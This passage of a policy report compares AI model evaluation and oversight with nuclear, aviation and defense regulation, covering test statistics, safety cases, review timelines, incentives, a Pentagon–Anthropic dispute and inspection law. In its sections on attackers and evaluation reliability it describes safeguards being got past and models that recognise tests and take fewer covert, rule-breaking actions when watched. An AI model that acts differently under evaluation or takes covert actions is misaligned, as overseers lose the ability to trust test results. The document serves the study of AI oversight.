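A company's engineers estimate the frequencies in its probabilistic risk assessment by listing events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and working out how often the safety systems would then fail. These estimates are less certain than they look. The commissioners acknowledged in 1986 that there was little experience of severe accidents to draw on, and the NRC (1997) reported that its staff had used the goals without attaching confidence levels. The estimates are probably better for comparing designs and finding weak points than for predicting how many accidents will happen.

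Weapons have more varied and usually less demanding requirements, such as a minimum range or hit rate. Firing enough missiles to check that they work 90 percent of the time would be possible but expensive, so programs fire a few and rely on simulations and component tests for the rest of the evidence.

### How much testing a target would take

Suppose a system has probability p of failing each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

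| Claim | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| A missile works at least 90 percent of the time | About 30 shots |
| Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| An AI model fails less than once in a million requests | 3 million trials |
| A large release less than once in a million reactor-years | 3 million reactor-years |
| A catastrophic aircraft failure less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

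A fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without a core melt to show, from operating experience alone, that it meets the core-damage goal.

Software is especially difficult to assess because it does not wear out at a rate that engineers can look up. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

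Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. After six fixes, one experimental program still failed on about 1 in 1,300 inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Other researchers are a little more hopeful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that testers can justify only relatively modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argued that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

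The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Companies can instead use "development assurance," a planned process for finding mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished software. The process must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires companies to document their work throughout, and regulators can audit those documents.

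An AI developer can document its work too, but the documents would prove less. An aircraft programmer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's weights.

### The yardsticks for AI

In nuclear power and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. AI companies mostly govern themselves and respond to conditions they have defined only loosely, according to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*.

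The main conditions are the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, such as the ability to substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. These thresholds are a sensible place to start, but they are not risk targets, because they don't specify how likely an attack is allowed to be. The company also has to decide which test scores amount to substantial help.

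A company can explain what a model's evaluation scores mean in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the company might claim that it can safely give its staff access to a model with hacking abilities. It would divide this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model can't leave its test environment, that monitoring would catch an employee who misused it, and that thieves couldn't copy the weights. Each claim would need its own evidence.

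A reviewer can attack a safety case at its weakest point, which is harder to do with a list of scores. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that better catalogs of AI risks have made it easier to adapt safety cases from nuclear power. It also describes how Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. A company that writes its own safety case could do the same, because it starts from the conclusion it wants to reach.

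The bigger difference from aviation is the evidence. A fault tree for an airliner can draw on decades of failure records, while an AI safety case may depend on a filter the company introduced a month earlier.

### Attackers and changed uses

Running three million trials is manageable for short tasks. If each trial took 10 seconds and the developer ran 1,000 at a time, the test would take about eight hours. If each trial took a full day, the test would take more than eight years. Even with no failures in testing, a model that answered a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times daily and still meet a target of one failure per million requests.

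But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way people will use the model. An attacker breaks both assumptions. Suppose one request in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random trials would have about a 74 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who looks for weak spots may find it, and can then use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate for those people is close to 100 percent, whatever the average is. The British testers who got past every layer of GPT-5's protection in 2025 did so by searching for weaknesses rather than sampling ordinary requests.

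Adding more safeguards helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if they fail independently, and filters trained on similar examples may miss the same attacks. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written versions of a program, since nobody could show that the versions would fail independently at such low rates.

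A change in how a model is used can also make old results irrelevant. A million harmless answers to customers' questions are little evidence of what the model would do with access to a company's network.

The older industries mostly leave deliberate attacks out of these numbers. The FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events that a safety analysis must consider. The NRC's 1983 policy statement left sabotage out of the safety goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk. Both industries deal with it mainly through separate security rules. AI reviewers can't exclude misuse in this way, because it is one of the main dangers they look for.

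Reviewers could still borrow the FAA's rule about single failures, which doesn't depend on a precise probability. They would assume that any one safeguard had failed and ask whether the others would prevent a disaster. The British testers did something similar when they attacked OpenAI's protections separately. Reviewers could also copy the FAA's treatment of missing data and assume that an attack will succeed unless the company has evidence that it won't.

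### How reliable are the evaluations?

Tests before release have missed serious problems, such as the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

In general, a test that finds a danger is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have realized that it was in a test.

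Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well several models could tell test material from records of real use, using 1,000 items. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test item and one real one, the model would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time.

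Recognizing a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and the experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Both studies used models from 2025, and today's more capable models are probably no worse at spotting a test.

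This also weakens the 3/n calculation. If a model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only 300,000 of three million trials are useful. The testers may not know that the upper bound has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000.

Testers can build tests from records of real work, which makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. They can also check the results against logs of how the model behaves inside the company. The model's reasoning may show that it has detected a test, but a model may also detect one without writing that down.

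### Years against months

Even with good yardsticks, a review has to finish while its results still matter.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | About 5 years |
| NuScale's first design, from application to staff approval | 44 months |
| NuScale's more powerful design | 29 months |
| Staff review of the Kemmerer construction permit | About 18 months |
| New deadline for a decision on building and running a reactor | 18 months |
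| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 months |
| Voluntary federal review of an AI model | Up to 30 days |

An 18-month review that began when Fable 5 came out in June 2026 would end in December 2027. If Anthropic kept up its pace of two new versions in five months, it would have released about seven more by then. A company that had to wait would be selling an outdated product against competitors that didn't, and the reviewers' tests might be out of date too.

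This is a good argument against copying the reactor timetable, but the comparison exaggerates the problem. Aircraft and reactor companies spend much of those years designing, building and testing, and would need that time even without a regulator. The FAA limits how long an application stays valid, normally to five years for an airliner. Reviewers can also handle a design that changes during the review. The NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, part of its final evaluation of NuScale's first design, is based on the fifth revision of the application, which NuScale submitted a month before the staff finished the evaluation.

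Officials could save time by reviewing a developer's methods once, as the NRC does with topical reports. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC has proposed under Executive Order 14300, would go further by letting the agency approve a company's program for checking its computer models. The company could then change some of its safety analysis methods without asking permission each time, if the new method passed the approved checks. The NRC would not accept one generic program for everything, because reactors and calculations differ too much.

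An AI regulator could similarly approve a procedure for measuring hacking ability, including the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. Officials would then mainly have to review the results for each new model. But a procedure that worked on one model may fail on the next if the new one recognizes the tests. The approval should therefore lapse when a model shows signs of recognizing them, or when models begin to get nearly perfect scores.

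Continuous review would spread the work out, as the FAA's milestones do for airliners. AI evaluators could follow a model through training and spend the last weeks before release on what had changed. This would require permanent staff, and they would still have little time if the developer chose the final version late.

The remaining option is to slow the releases. A 30-day review would take up about a fifth of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and a 90-day review nearly three-fifths. Neither would necessarily make releases less frequent, because a company could train its next model while officials examined the current one. Each model would come out later, but the gap between models could stay at five months. The wait that Amodei proposed would slow development more, because it would also delay work on the next model.

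A fixed wait also gives competitors outside the system a head start of the same length. Officials could keep the wait short by agreeing with the developer beforehand on the tests and on which results would delay a release. Otherwise the two sides might spend most of the 90 days arguing about what the scores meant.

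## What makes companies open their work to government

A developer whose competitors skip a voluntary review has good reason to skip it too. Reactor, aircraft and weapons companies put up with years of review because the government controls something they need.

### Licences, certificates and payments

Federal law bars companies from building or running a commercial reactor without an NRC licence. TerraPower met NRC staff often before it applied because it would have to answer their questions eventually, and answering them early was cheaper. The NRC's licensing power therefore gives it years of insight, even though it uses that power mainly at the end of the process.

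The FAA has power over manufacturers because airlines cannot carry passengers in a jet until the FAA certifies it. Airlines can order a jet long before then, but manufacturers usually collect much of the price on delivery, so every finished jet awaiting certification ties up their money.

In defense, the government can withhold payment, reject what the contractor delivers or give the next contract to another company. These threats are weaker when the government has few other suppliers. The Navy, for example, still planned to support the shipyard building its frigates after cancelling most of the ships.

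Companies are also more willing to show unfinished work if reviewers have time to read it, and charging fees helps an agency hire enough staff. The NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, which makes it easier for Congress to pay for reviewers. The FAA generally does not charge American manufacturers for certification, so its staffing depends more on what Congress will spend.

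### Shared liability and peer inspection

Nuclear companies also have financial reasons to let outsiders in, since each could have to pay for a competitor's accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors contribute too, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the companies' liability ends there unless Congress decides otherwise.

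The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a confidential grade. The teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, and the industry's property insurer has used the grades in setting premiums.

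INPO's peer inspectors noticed management problems early at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but it took the regulator's power to make the company act. INPO cannot close a plant, and it privately criticized Peach Bottom's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

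*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation. It argues that similar bodies could reduce the risks of frontier AI by using the companies' expertise and resources, and it makes recommendations to national regulators and to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

The Forum began as a place for research and information sharing and had no inspections like INPO's. Introducing them would be harder than it was for nuclear power. Most electric companies in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable training methods, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors. But AI developers, like reactor owners,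 do have a reason to cooperate, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them.

### What Washington can use instead

A company needs no federal permission to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. The government is also a small customer. Its largest known agreement with Anthropic before their dispute in 2026 was worth at most $200 million over two years.

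Officials can order a model off the market, as they did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. But that order came after release, and an emergency order is a poor way to learn about a model that officials do not yet know exists.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required earlier reports from companies without a new law. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The order applied to companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe their training plans and their security for the weights, and share the results of safety tests.

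The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on large training runs they planned for the next six months. Officials could therefore have learned of a model before its training began. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

A later president could try again, since the act allows inspections of premises as well as demands for records. But Congress has to keep renewing the act, and the maximum penalty for refusing is a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. A court might also doubt that testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon has much to do with industrial capacity. The government could answer that the military relies on these models and needs to know whether they are safe and secure. Even if the government won, it would get only information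 and need another law to make a company change anything.

States can impose duties on companies that do business within their borders, as California has with SB 53. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which could give officials information that a company would rather withhold. But its penalties are small compared with what a large developer might lose by delaying a model.

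Liability is a less direct substitute. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test the model carefully, and an insurer could insist on inspecting the model before covering the developer. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets, and victims might be unable to show which model helped an attacker. Lawsuits can also discourage openness, because a frank report to the government may later become evidence against the company. Aviation law addresses a similar problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

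Congress could limit AI developers' liability in exchange for insurance and inspection, as it did for nuclear plant operators. This might appeal to companies that worry about enormous claims. But the public would bear any costs above the limit, and insurers would have trouble pricing coverage without a record of past accidents.

The remaining option is a voluntary agreement. Developers have some reasons to sign one, including the chance to benefit from the government's classified knowledge of foreign hackers and weapons programs, and the hope of avoiding stricter laws. These reasons are weaker when a test might delay a launch than when it is likely to help the company.

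### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Department of War tried to use its purchasing power against Anthropic to gain the freedom to use Claude as it wished. It was not asking to see more of how Anthropic developed Claude, but the dispute is still good evidence of what a government can get as a customer.

The department had already obtained a lot through ordinary contracting. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Officials can learn a good deal about the finished model this way,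 but the tests start too late for them to learn much about how Anthropic made it.

In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Using the act this way would have relied on its power to compel production, which is separate from its power to demand information.

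Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. By then, according to Lawfare, the government had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic did not give in, even though it estimated that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so most of the pressure came from the government's ability to tell other companies not to buy from Anthropic, rather than from the loss of the department's own purchases.

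### What the courts have decided

The two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the older of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her ruling also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, though she noted that the department could still choose another AI supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

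On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a risk without any bad motive, because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the department could not be expected to keep using models "trapped in amber." The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

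On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply or run, but the wider bans remain blocked.

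### What purchasing power can buy

The department had a more reasonable worry than its public statements suggested. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with a hidden change. Lin faulted officials for not explaining why their own tests wouldn't catch such a change. Tests of the finished product might miss it, because a model can recognize when it is being tested. Following the model through training would have been better than relying on those tests alone, but it would have required closer cooperation with a company that Hegseth had just accused of betrayal.

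Government purchasing power works best when a supplier wants the contract and gives up little by meeting the condition. A few large agencies could probably get early test results by refusing to buy from any developer that withheld them, especially if several developers were competing for the work. They would have trouble getting something a company considered essential to its business or principles.

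Harsh penalties may also make companies less candid. Amodei had told officials in detail how Claude might fail in the uses they wanted. Government insight depends on this kind of information. Lin found that the department punished Anthropic largely for discussing the dispute publicly, and the appeals court disagreed. Whichever court is right, another developer might conclude it is safer to say less about its model's weaknesses.

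Anthropic briefed several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model, before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave some of them access. Officials learned about the model without using their purchasing power, because both sides wanted to protect important software from hackers. Shared interests like this can quickly give officials access to a company's work, but they would help less with a danger the company preferred not to discuss.

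### When inspectors need a warrant

Congress could replace these substitutes with a law letting inspectors enter AI companies, but under the Fourth Amendment, inspectors generally need a business owner's consent or a warrant. They can get a warrant for a routine safety inspection by showing that they chose the company under a reasonable, neutral plan, even without evidence that it has broken a rule.

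In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show police their guest records on demand. The court ruled this way because the ordinance gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. The court suggested that police could use a simple administrative subpoena and, if they feared an owner would alter the records, guard the records until a hearing.

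Closely regulated industries are an exception, because their owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. The Supreme Court had recognized only four such industries by then: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have also applied the exception to nuclear power. Even in these industries, warrantless inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit their time, place and scope.

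### Could frontier AI fit the exception?

Supporters of inspection can argue that frontier AI, unlike hotels, is dangerous. The court contrasted hotels with industries that pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare," and AI models have already broken into other companies' systems. An AI developer could also delete a log or swap one model version for another in seconds, so advance notice might defeat an inspection.

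The AI industry's youth is not necessarily an obstacle to warrantless inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could face them. The Court said it would be absurd if new and hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant.

The strongest counterargument is that frontier AI is barely regulated. Mines and gun dealers had to follow detailed federal rules, but no federal law sets safety standards for training or using a frontier model. Congress probably couldn't solve this just by passing an inspection law and citing it as proof of close regulation. In *Patel*, the court warned against an exception so broad that it would displace the general rule, and found that ordinary licensing and health rules did not make hotels a closely regulated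 industry.

An AI company's computers also hold millions of customers' private conversations, so searching them is more intrusive than inspecting the cars in a junkyard. Inspectors may not need to arrive unannounced, because a law could require developers to preserve their logs automatically. The law could also give developers a quick hearing when they object to a demand.

A law that only allowed inspections would therefore probably not bring AI developers within the exception. It would be much more likely to succeed if Congress also required a licence and set detailed safety standards, because the industry would then look more like nuclear power. Even without those requirements, Congress could rely on subpoenas and administrative warrants for reports and occasional visits. But a company could contest one request after another, so for evaluators who come every day, the government would do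 better to get the company's consent through a contract or a licence.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies may have to show regulators their trade secrets, but the government can owe them compensation if it then reveals those secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that if the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed a pesticide maker's data that the law had promised to keep secret, it could amount to taking the company's property. The company had no such claim for data it had submitted knowing that the agency might disclose it.

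An AI law should therefore state from the start who may see a developer's secrets. Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticide in exchange for its data. A developer that needs no licence would receive nothing comparable, and that difference favors the developer. Keeping the information inside the government avoids most of this problem, and a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorization can already go to prison.

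The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say, even in a report the public never sees. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on a contested subject. AI developers could make the same objection to a duty to assess catastrophic risk.

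The government would have some good arguments. Whether a model can break into a network is more like a question about product safety than one about which online content harms children, and courts have long accepted that companies must report facts about dangerous products. A law would still be easier to defend if it mainly required companies to report facts, such as a model's score on a hacking test, the tools it had and the date its developer's staff began using it.
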